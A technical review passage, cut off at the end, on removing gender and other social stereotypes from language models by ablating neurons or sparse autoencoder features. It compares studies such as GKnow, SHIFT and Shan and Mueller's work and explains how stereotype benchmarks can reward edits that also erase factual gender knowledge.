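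The edit weakened the preference for the expected gender more on factual prompts than on stereotypical ones. On stereotypical prompts, the expected answer was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before the edit and 2.0 times as likely afterwards. On factual prompts, the ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5.

These figures also understate the damage. The three columns add up to 100%, so they appear to show how probability is split among these three answers, leaving out every other word the model might write. Veloso and Schütze also report the gap between the masculine and feminine answers, apparently using the model's full probabilities. It fell from 21.8 points to 7.5 on stereotypical prompts and from 43.8 to 18.0 on factual ones, drops of about 66% and 59%.

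Some of the missing probability went to words that do not fit. Zeroing five neurons in Olmo changed the ten most likely next words for each pronoun prompt about stereotyped jobs and traits. Across the prompts, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344. An edit that makes a model write a verb where the sentence needs "she" or "they" harms its grammar as well as weakening its stereotypes.

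### Controls

Switching off any 50 neurons might cause this kind of damage, as might setting neurons to zero when their normal values are far from zero. Veloso and Schütze tested both possibilities. They also tried editing the neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical but not factual prompts, which would be the natural target for a selective edit. The table shows the expected answer's share before and after each edit of 50 neurons.

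| Edit | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, top neurons set to zero | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
| Llama, top neurons set to their average | 67.7% → 61.5% | 91.5% → 88.2% |
| Olmo, top neurons set to their average | 63.7% → 49.8% | 90.1% → 57.5% |
| Llama, random neurons set to zero | 67.7% → 67.7% | 91.5% → 91.5% |
| Llama, stereotype-only neurons set to zero | 67.7% → 68.0% | 91.5% → 91.8% |

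Switching off random neurons made no difference, so the top neurons have a special role in gender. In Llama, setting the top neurons to their average did much less damage than setting them to zero, which suggests that part of the original damage came from the unusual value. Using the average did not help factual gender in Olmo, where the expected answer lost 33 points on factual prompts and only 14 on stereotypical ones.

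Switching off the stereotype-only neurons was the most informative control. It did no harm, but it also did not reduce the stereotype or change any of the model's preferred answers. The stereotype in Llama therefore seems to depend largely on neurons that the model also uses for factual gender.

One neuron in Olmo's last layer ranked highly for predicting pronouns from explicit gender words, names, factual nouns and stereotypes. Its output most reduces the probability of "she", "her", "herself" and "woman", and the words whose probability it most increases include "spokesman" and "handsome". By the last layer, the model may simply be raising or lowering the probability of "she", regardless of the type of cue.

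### How a stereotype test rewards the damage

Suppose a model's preference for "she" over "he" is a number $s$, and the probability of "she" is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. If $s$ is 4 after "sister" and 1 after "nurse", the model writes "she" 98% of the time after "sister" and 73% after "nurse". An edit that halves every gender signal lowers these figures to 88% and 62%. A test with only nurse sentences would show a clear improvement, because 62% is closer to an even split, but the edit also raises the error rate after "sister" from 2% to 12%.

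StereoSet has this weakness. Veloso and Schütze used the 104 gender items in which the missing word comes last. When they zeroed 50 neurons in Llama, the stereotypical option's share fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and the anti-stereotypical option's rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the direction that counts as progress. On StereoSet alone, the edit would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly beneficial.

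Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, had already designed a test to expose this problem. They collected sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and hid one gendered word in each. In 1,522 of the sentences nothing indicates which gender the word should have, and in the other 984 the context makes it clear. For each sentence, let $\tau^{m}$ and $\tau^{f}$ be the probabilities of the likeliest masculine and feminine words. The scores are

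$$GSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\lvert \tau_n^{m} - \tau_n^{f}\rvert \ \text{(clear)}, \qquad GNS = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\lvert \tau_n^{m} - \tau_n^{f}\rvert \ \text{(unclear)}.$$

Both scores should be high, so a model does well only if it distinguishes the genders when the context does. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A human annotator scored 93.85 out of 100 overall. One flaw is that the first score ignores which gender the model rates as more likely, so a model that confidently wrote "he" for every sister would get full marks on it.

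Zakizadeh and colleagues used the test on older debiasing methods, most of which retrain the model.

| BERT-base | Gender clear (GSS) | Gender unclear (GNS) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Training on text with genders swapped | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |
| More dropout in training | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Auto-Debias trains the model to give similar predictions for different groups. It made the model almost perfectly neutral but removed most of its ability to tell the genders apart. Dropout, which disables random units during training, did slightly better overall than no debiasing, but in BERT-large it cut the score for telling the genders apart from 64.8 to 19.7. Loss of factual gender is therefore a risk of debiasing in general, not just of ablation.

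Veloso and Schütze also ran a small part of *DiFair*. In the 49 sentences where gender was clear, zeroing only ten neurons in Llama significantly reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words, from 45.6 points to 40.3. In the 63 sentences where gender was unclear, the gap was already small and did not change significantly.

### Neuron edits that reported success

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, reported one of the best-known successes. Their method scores neurons by how much they widen the difference between the probabilities of "female" and "male" in sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___", whereas plain integrated gradients scores them by how much they raise the probability of "female". The researchers zeroed every neuron that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. For gender in BERT, this was about one neuron per case.

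In RoBERTa, another early model, the stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 62.5 to 57.4, where 50 is ideal, and the language modelling score stayed near 91. When Liu and colleagues instead selected neurons with plain integrated gradients for each group separately, the stereotype score fell further, to 53.8, but the language modelling score dropped from 91.7 to 30.6.

This comparison raises a reasonable objection to the *GKnow* experiment, which used plain integrated gradients. That method would give a high rank to a neuron that makes the model more likely to answer with any gender, even if the neuron favored neither women nor men. Zeroing such neurons could explain some of the shift towards neutral answers and stray verbs. Liu and colleagues also found little overlap between the neurons for different judgements, such as negative and positive adjectives, whereas one would expect those judgements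 to share general gender neurons.

But selecting neurons by the difference between "female" and "male" does not separate stereotypes from facts, because a neuron that carries factual gender also widens that difference. Liu and colleagues tested this better selection method only on StereoSet, not on the factual prompts, so their results do not show whether RoBERTa could still identify a sister as female.

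Yu and Ananiadou's *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* checked more of the model's abilities. Some second-layer neurons, active at the marker that opens every text, seemed to matter for gender bias, but zeroing two of them cut Llama-7B's accuracy on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The paper's method therefore excludes such neurons. It switches off each of 150 candidates in turn and selects for editing the 50 whose removal reduces bias without harming arithmetic.

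The table compares this method with two cruder ways of picking 50 neurons in the same model. The StereoSet figure is *icat*, a score that combines stereotyping and language modelling. Higher scores are supposed to be better.

| Neurons zeroed | StereoSet (*icat*) | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Yu and Ananiadou's selection | 61.6 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
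| Largest activations | 62.8 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 70.4 | 28.5% | 2.0% |

The model with the best StereoSet result can no longer do reading comprehension or addition. It scored well even on *icat*, a combined score meant to penalize such damage. One possible reason is the looser way of counting *lms* described earlier, which would give a random model an *icat* of about 67, well above the unedited Llama's score.

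The careful selection avoided this, but it improved the StereoSet score by only three points, and its effect on factual gender was not tested. It may have had one, because one of the gender neurons that Yu and Ananiadou identified, which is far more active after "nurse" than after "guard", also promotes "mother", "daughter" and "sister". Zeroing that neuron would remove one of the model's links from "nurse" to "woman", and might also remove some of its ability to produce words for family members.

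*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier edit to the opposite link, from a person's gender to a job. Zeroing 18 neurons reduced the difference between women and men in the probabilities of 32 professions by 35.7%. The words that one of these neurons promotes most are all professions. Its activation was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". The neuron carries information about work, which is relevant to both women and men, but the model uses it far more for women. Zeroing it could narrow the gap by making the model worse at naming women's jobs, and measuring only the gap would not reveal this.

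*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) also reports that suppressing a small set of neurons reduced stereotypes with little harm to performance on software engineering tasks. These tasks rarely depend on factual gender, such as knowing that a sister is "she".

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) adapted the method of Liu and colleagues to newer models, four languages and seven kinds of bias. The largest reduction in bias was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where zeroing the neurons cut the bias score on BBQ from 0.47 to 0.07 but also lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 53.5% to 43.2%. In the other two models, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, bias fell by 22% and 26%, and accuracy fell by 4.4 and 1.5 points.

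The evaluation used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, in which the right answer is "unknown". A model that chose at random would name the stereotyped person as often as the other and so score zero for bias, the same as an unbiased model. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore be due to confusion. Disambiguated questions would help settle this, because a confused model would get those wrong.

Gamboa and colleagues also found that the neurons for gender bias were often the same as those for other biases. On average, about 35% of the gender neurons in Llama and 44% in Olmo were shared with any one other category, such as religion or age. An edit aimed at gender would also change how the model treats groups in those other categories.

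Newer methods still choose neurons by comparing groups. *Fairness Pruning* describes a method that looks for neurons that react differently when only a demographic attribute in the prompt changes. Changing "man" to "woman" changes factual gender, so this search is likely to find the neurons shared between stereotypes and factual gender that caused the problem in *GKnow*.

### Feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons

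Most of these studies treat gender as binary. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* adds a third category for words such as "they" and "firefighter". Researchers You, Nikeghbal and Diesner selected neurons specific to each category in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one form, such as the feminine, while masking the neurons for the other two categories.

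The edit was precise but weak. When the target was feminine, the share of feminine words in Qwen's output rose by 0.17 percentage points on the larger dataset, and the shares of the other two categories fell slightly. That is about one extra feminine word in every 30 sentences of 20 words. Most other changes were also below one point. Two older ways of choosing neurons had much larger effects, often in the wrong direction. One of them lowered the share of feminine words by four points when the target was feminine.

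Two human annotators were more positive. One found the intended gender in 85% of the outputs before the edit and 99% after it, and the other found it in 87% before and 94% after. They disagreed about whether the edit preserved the meaning of the sentences. One of them saw a slight improvement, while the other saw a drop from 93% to 86%.

The neutral category was the hardest to control. Masking the feminine and masculine neurons in Llama reduced neutral words by 0.31 points on one dataset and had no effect on the other. Neutral words may not have their own neurons as "she" and "he" do, since "person" and "they" occur in all sorts of text.

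The study does not compare stereotypes with factual gender. Its larger dataset consists of sentences with an explicitly gendered or neutral noun and a matching pronoun, so the neurons it finds probably encode factual gender. The results resemble the *GKnow* control in that switching off neurons that respond to only one thing seems safe but does not change much.

### Limits of the evidence

*GKnow* is the only one of these studies to ablate neurons and test factual and stereotypical gender together, and it covers two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. In *DiFair*, larger versions of the same model were generally better at telling the genders apart when the context made gender clear, but slightly less neutral when it did not. Larger models might also have less overlap between the neurons that store stereotypes and those that store facts, but nobody has tested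 this with ablation.

The results also apply only to English, where gender appears mainly in pronouns and certain nouns. In languages such as German or Spanish, articles and adjectives also depend on gender, so losing factual gender might do more harm there. The *GKnow* stereotypes are limited to jobs and traits, and the tests accept only "she" and "he" as gendered pronouns. The ablation results combine prompts about women and men. This could hide an important difference, because Llama gave "she" an average probability of only 15% after feminine stereotypes, compared with 55% for "he" after masculine ones.

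The neuron may be the wrong unit to switch off, because superposition can spread a feature over many neurons. Two features could then use the same 50 neurons in different combinations. Zeroing those neurons would damage both features, even though a finer edit could separate them. Attention heads also carry gender information, and researchers have ablated them in translation models. Ablating sparse features has given a more favorable result.

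## Switching off sparse features: when bias can be separated from recognition

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT, a procedure for inspecting a classifier's sparse features and ablating those that the task does not need. They tested it on the harsh version of *Bias in Bios*, in which every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman.

### SHIFT

The researchers trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B. They estimated which sparse features most influenced the classifiers' answers, and found 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies. They set these features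 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained each classifier on the same biased data.

The table gives results on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender (ideally 50%), and "worst group" is its lowest accuracy among the four groups (male and female professors and nurses).

| Edit | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
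|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons most involved in gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| None, but trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect. Gender still predicted every answer in the retrained classifier's training data, but the classifier mostly didn't go back to using it, so the remaining features probably carried much more information about profession than about gender.

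The neuron edit had an advantage over SHIFT because the researchers used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for the gender signal. It still did worse, and in Gemma it slightly increased the reliance on gender. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender also help to identify the profession. But they edited equal numbers of neurons and features, which may not be a fair comparison. In their experiments on grammar, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Switching off 55 neurons is therefore probably a much smaller edit than switching off 55 features.

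Critics object that the task is too easy. Ten of the 55 Pythia features come directly after the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. At that point, the model has not combined information from different words, so these features can do little more than recognise tokens such as "she". Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, with 72.3% in the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84%, with 58.5% in the worst group.

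The critics then tried the task without any sparse features. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data and trained an ordinary classifier on activations from Pythia's first layer. It got 93.7% of the professions right overall, and 89.2% in the worst group. With activations from layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns was not enough to remove gender bias from a classifier that chose among 28 occupations. SHIFT's task is easier because the classifier only has to tell nurses from professors. The result therefore shows that a person can find and remove the features for obvious gender words, but not that the method can separate subtler associations, such as the one between women and care work. The task also never requires the classifier to know anyone's gender, so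 it can't show whether the model can still recognize a person's gender after the edit.

### Names, professions and education in Gemma 2

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested recognition and bias together. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each one. In two tasks it labelled first names, once by gender (male or female) and once by race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic). In two others it gave the same labels to professions such as "nurse" and "engineer", and in a fifth it matched professions to levels of education. Shan and Mueller treat the gender or race of a name as something the model should recognise, and any preference for one gender or race when labelling a profession as a stereotype.

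They looked for the features to ablate in two ways. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the label the model writes:

$$IE = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f = 0)$$

where $y$ is the first token of the label and $f$ is the feature's activation. They approximated this with integrated gradients, the method that Veloso and Schütze used to score neurons. The alternative was to calculate how strongly each feature's activation correlated with a given label. Either way, they took the top 100 features in each layer they edited and set them to zero at the last token of each name or profession.

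For names, the measure was accuracy. For professions, it was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution:

$$KL(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers with label $c$, and $R(c)$ is its share in the reference. The published values are consistent with base-2 logarithms. For gender and race, the reference is an even split. If the model calls a profession female every time, the score is 1. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is 0.28, and if it does so half the time, the score is 0. With four races, the maximum is 2. For education, the reference is the actual distribution in US labour statistics, because professions differ in the education they require.

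| Source of the features | Chosen by | Accuracy on names | Profession bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: no edit | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 (−6.1%) |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 (−4.4%) |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 (−3.5%) |
| Race: no edit | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 (−34.2%) |
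| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 (+23.6%) |
| Race of names | Both methods | 95.1% | 1.784 (+96%) |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 (+11.1%) |

Ablating the gender-name features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by 6.1% and raised name accuracy by 0.8% of its starting value. The equivalent edit for race reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered name accuracy by 2.1%. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes are independent of those behind recognition, and that gender bias is easier to separate than race bias.

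The 6.1% reduction in gender bias is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328. Each of the 41 professions appears eight times in the prompts, and nearly all of them had the same score before and after the edit. The few that improved include cook, CEO and supervisor, whose scores fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54. A profession that gets the same gender all eight times scores 1, and changing one answer lowers the score by 0.54, to 0.46. The fall for cook fits one changed answer out of seven. Averaged over all 41 professions, these three falls come to 0.041, almost all of the total reduction of 0.042.

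The race edit had a much larger effect. The score fell by 1.45 for sheriff, 1.27 for engineer, 1.09 for cashier and 0.99 for developer. It rose for some other professions, including janitor (by 0.36), sewer (0.31) and carpenter (0.26), so an edit that reduces bias on average can still increase it for particular jobs. Shan and Mueller take these differences to mean that race bias is more entangled with recognition than gender bias is. But the race edit removed a third of the bias while lowering accuracy by only two points, and the gender edit changed so little that it gives little evidence about whether gender bias is separable.

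### Prior collapse

For education, attribution gave the worst result. Ablating the features it selected raised the KL divergence from 1.692 to 2.969, an increase of 75.5%, while ablating those selected by correlation lowered it by 30.7%.

Shan and Mueller call the failure prior collapse. The model defaulted to one common answer, a bachelor's degree, whatever the profession. Before the edit, 75% of its answers for teachers were "Bachelor" and 25% were "Master". Afterwards, all were "Bachelor". For counselors, "Bachelor" rose from 25% to 86%, and "Master" disappeared. Attribution selects the features that contribute most to the model's answers, so removing them can destroy the model's information about a profession and leave only its general tendency to produce certain labels.

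A similar loss of knowledge could look like an improvement in the gender and race tasks. If the model lost its associations between professions and labels and spread its answers evenly, it would get a perfect score of 0. Name accuracy only partly guards against this, because a model could lose information about professions and still recognise names.

The education results also show that edits aimed at one kind of bias changed another. Ablating the education features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by 9.7%, more than ablating the gender features did. Ablating the features that attribution chose for the gender of professions moved the education answers about 34% further from the labour statistics.

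The correlation edit did not improve the results for every profession either. Before the edit, the model always gave lawyers a doctoral degree. Afterwards, it did so 43% of the time and split the rest evenly between bachelor's and master's degrees. That is hard to count as a correction, since US lawyers normally need a professional degree, which the official statistics group with doctorates.

### What the ablated features respond to

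The most influential features for gender and race that Shan and Mueller could interpret respond to formal and technical language, rather than to words like "woman" or to particular names. One is active on numbers and time periods, another on technical descriptions of algorithms, and two on programming syntax. They suggest that the model links formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups, so removing these features weakens the stereotype without affecting the recognition of names.

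A simpler explanation is that features for syntax and numbers may help the model produce the format the prompts require. That format is exactly eight lines, each with a word, a dash and a label, which looks more like computer code or a table than ordinary prose. If so, zeroing these features would disturb how the model chooses a label in this task, whether or not they have anything to do with stereotypes.

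Two other results fit this explanation. Ablating the attribution features for the gender of professions raised the output's perplexity by 70.5%, as measured with GPT-2 Large. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. Shan and Mueller attribute such increases partly to stray punctuation and irregular spacing. The edits also worked less well when the model had to write the label before the word. In that format, the gender edits reduced bias but worsened name recognition, and every race edit increased bias and lowered accuracy. Shan and Mueller conclude that the features depend on the task's format.

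Their best evidence for a real reduction in gender bias comes from Winogender, a set of 720 ordinary sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation, as when an engineer is "she". Ablating the attribution features for the gender of professions raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy over all 720 rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, so accuracy on the other 480 barely fell, staying at about 83%.

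All four ways of choosing features gave similar gains on the difficult sentences, between 8.7 and 10 points. One of them, correlation, had no such effect on the lists of professions, which makes it less likely that the lists and the sentences measure the same thing. Winogender does not test whether the model links "sister" with "she". A model that used no information about gender could still get every sentence right from the rest of the context.

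### Features that detect and features that drive

Attribution and correlation can select different features because a feature that responds to a concept may not affect what the model writes about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 words that a feature's decoder direction most favors. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strongly increase the feature's activation and see whether the listed words become more likely. The score is the change in

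$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked word on the list, $r$ is its rank among all the words the model could write next, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues increased its activation, they saw no useful effect before the model began to repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Increasing its activation by the right amount produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

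Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering work two to three times better on a standard benchmark.

For gender, an early feature might detect "sister" while a late one raises the probability of "she". Removing the early feature could also remove information about family, and removing the late one would affect "she" after both "sister" and "nurse". The middle layers may be the best place to separate a stereotype from factual gender, after the model has linked "nurse" to women but before it has used that link to predict a pronoun. However, these scores are least informative about what features do in those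 layers.

A feature with a low output score may still be unsafe to remove, because the score measures the immediate effect of adding more of the feature, and later layers may depend on it in other ways. The features directly after Pythia's embedding could only detect words, but ablating them greatly changed the classifier's answers.

### Why correlation is a poor guide to an edit

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the mismatch. Correlations are measured on activations that occur on natural texts, but an edit may produce a combination of activations that never occurs on them. No amount of data from natural texts can determine what the model will do with such a combination.

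Their simplest example has two numbers that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and a model that uses only the second, so its output is $F(H) = H_2$. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Similarly, a feature for "sister" and a feature for "female" might always fire together, while the model uses only "female" to choose the pronoun. Both features would correlate equally well with "she", so someone selecting features by correlation would have no reason to prefer one over the other, but switching off "sister" would not change the pronoun.

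Guo and colleagues tested this on four models with 11 tasks, such as naming capital cities and adding numbers. They switched off single features and compared the results with two predictions. The gradient-based prediction had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where the edit had any effect. The linear-probe prediction was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because the probe often predicted no change. For the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

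None of these tasks involved bias, but the argument applies to any feature selected by correlation and then edited. It explains why ablating features that correlate with race could increase bias in Gemma. Selecting features by attribution isn't necessarily safe either, as the education result shows, because attribution predicts whether an edit will have a large effect on a chosen output, and that effect can be harmful.

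*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the highest-ranked features is not the best way to choose features for steering, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behavior often work about as well as the top ones. This fits with feature splitting, since a ranking may pick some parts of a split feature and miss others.

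### Stereotypes in four languages

The bias experiments so far ablated many features at once and used only English. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) switched off features one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using four sets of sparse autoencoders. To find candidate features, they took questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish from a multilingual version of BBQ and compared each feature's activation on the stereotypical and alternative answers. They then measured the effect of each ablation on SHADES, a separate collection of stereotypes, in the same languages except Turkish.

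Most of the features with available descriptions seemed to be about the right subject. In one set of autoencoders for Llama, 123 of 139 features matched the social category researchers had selected them for. The gender features responded mainly to words with factual gender, such as pronouns, nouns like "women" and "men", and family roles like "mother" and "father". The selection method makes this likely, because two answers to a question such as "the woman" and "the man" differ in factual gender as well as in whether they fit the stereotype.

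Removing such a feature could reduce or increase bias. The following figures cover all the social categories in the study, and a negative average means less bias.

| Autoencoders | Features tested | Ablations that reduced bias | Average change in bias | Similar effect across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope (English) | 535 | 62.5% | −0.0553 | 18% |
| Gemma-Scope (English) | 744 | 58.1% | −0.0156 | 6% |
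| Qwen-Multi (multilingual) | 702 | 50.6% | −0.0008 | 6% |
| Llama-Multi (multilingual) | 499 | 43.4% | +0.0002 | 7% |

With the multilingual autoencoders, a feature's link to a stereotype predicted whether removing it would reduce bias about as well as a coin toss. For disability, ablation increased bias by an average of 0.280 with Llama-Scope and reduced it by an average of 0.090 with Gemma-Scope. A feature that distinguishes the stereotypical answer from the alternative can also help suppress the stereotype.

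The averages for the multilingual autoencoders may be near zero because these autoencoders are not very sparse. About 10,800 features are active at once in Llama-Multi and 26,900 in Qwen-Multi, compared with 50 in Llama-Scope. Removing one feature out of thousands is unlikely to do much. But the autoencoders also differ in training data and size, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues do not single out a cause.

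A feature counted as acting alike across languages if the standard deviation of its effects, divided by the size of its average effect, was below 0.5. A feature that changed bias by −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 in the three languages would pass, while one with effects of −0.6, −0.1 and +0.2 would fail. Between 6% and 18% of features passed, depending on the autoencoder. An edit tested only in English would therefore often have a different effect in Spanish or Dutch.

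No feature passed the same test across social categories. A feature could fail because it affected only gender, which would suit someone who wants to reduce gender bias and leave everything else alone. It could also fail because it reduced gender bias but increased age bias. The result rules out a single feature that reduces every kind of bias by a similar amount, but it doesn't show how many features affect only one category.

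Tumurchuluun and colleagues also found that stereotypes were easiest to detect in the model's middle layers but most affected the answer at the last layer, a gap of 36% to 53% of the model's depth. Features found in the layer where a probe works best may therefore detect stereotypes well but be poor targets for editing.

### Comparison with the neuron experiments

Shan and Mueller found that removing sparse features preserved recognition. In the *GKnow* experiments, however, zeroing neurons weakened factual gender knowledge as well as stereotypes. The two studies edited different units, but they also differed in other ways.

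| | Neurons (Veloso and Schütze) | Sparse features (Shan and Mueller) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 100 features in each edited layer of Gemma-2-9B |
| Test of stereotypes | Gendered word after a job or trait | "Male" or "Female" for a profession |
| Test of factual gender | Gendered word after "sister", "she" or a name | "Male" or "Female" for a name |
| Measure | Probability of the expected word | Label the model writes |
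| Effect on stereotypes | 67.7% → 47.0% | KL 0.686 → 0.644 |
| Effect on factual gender | 91.5% → 79.9% | 87.3% → 88.0% |

The tests of factual gender use different cues. First names are only one of the cues in *GKnow*, and the Gemma tasks include no pronouns or family words. A model could still label "Mary" as female while becoming less likely to write "she" after "sister".

The measures also differ in sensitivity. If the probability of the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, the model still writes that label and its accuracy does not change, but *GKnow* would record a large loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because zeroing neurons also changed Llama's preferred answer on about a tenth of the factual prompts, and nothing similar happened to the names in Gemma.

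The size of the effect on stereotypes matters most. Zeroing neurons changed Llama's stereotypes a lot, while the gender edit in Gemma seems to have changed about three answers. An edit that does very little will usually leave recognition intact. In *GKnow*, switching off the neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypes was harmless because it also did very little. The results on professions and names are therefore compatible with neurons and sparse features facing the same trade-off.

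Two other results favor sparse features. SHIFT outperformed ablating neurons on the same task and models, although the task did not require factual gender. On Winogender, ablating sparse features substantially reduced stereotypes with little loss elsewhere, but this result did not test factual gender either. A much better comparison would run the *GKnow* prompts before and after ablating enough sparse features to produce a similar drop in stereotypes.

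### Partial suppression

Setting a feature to zero treats all its activations alike, even if high values mostly occur with one concept and low values with another. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose reducing each activation according to how typical it is of the concept to be removed. If $a$ is the activation and $f_m(a)$ is how common that value is in texts about concept $m$, the edited activation is

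$$a' = (1 - \pi)\,a, \qquad \pi = \frac{f_{\text{target}}(a)}{\sum_m f_m(a)}.$$

The method sets values that occur only with the target concept to zero and doesn't change values that never occur with it. The method also doesn't change values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on labels such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech. They measured how much more accuracy the model lost on the target concept than on the others, so a higher figure is better. These results are for news topics in Gemma-2-2B, using an autoencoder with about 65,000 features.

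| Edit | Difference in accuracy loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, set to zero | 0.096 | 16.9 |
| Neurons, partly suppressed | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| Sparse features, set to zero | 0.602 | 4.76 |
| Sparse features, partly suppressed | 0.601 | 0.23 |

Partial suppression did far less damage to the model's fluency, with the smallest increase in perplexity in all 25 comparisons on Gemma. Under partial suppression, sparse features gave more selective results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but under full masking they did so in only 19 of 40. The editing method may therefore matter as much as the choice between neurons and sparse features.

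The method would need changes before it could be used on gender. Suppose the target is "female", the only other concept is "male", and a kinship feature has the same range of activations for both. Then $\pi$ is 0.5, and the edit halves the feature for everyone, even though the feature carries no information about gender. With 14 concepts instead of two, the reduction would be only about 7%.

The method can also reverse a difference between groups. Suppose a care-work feature is usually near 5 in texts about women and near 3 in texts about men. If a value of 5 is three times as common for women, $\pi$ is 0.75 and the edit turns 5 into 1.25. If a value of 3 is three times as common for men, $\pi$ is 0.25 and 3 becomes 2.25. The feature would then be stronger in the men's texts than in the women's. Partial suppression is meant to erase one concept and keep the others, whereas the goal of debiasing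 is usually to treat two groups alike.

### Projecting with the encoder

The last refinement deals with features that combine gender with something women and men share. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They argue that its sparse features stand for something closer to "human and male" and "human and female" than to "male" and "female" alone. Removing such features also removes information about people in general, such as their hair.

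Their method uses the encoder directions, which detect the features, instead of the decoder directions, which write them back. It selects 16 features related to gender and trains a classifier to predict gender from them. The classifier's weights $w_i$ then combine the encoder directions $e_i$ into a single axis, which the method projects out of the image's vector $x$:

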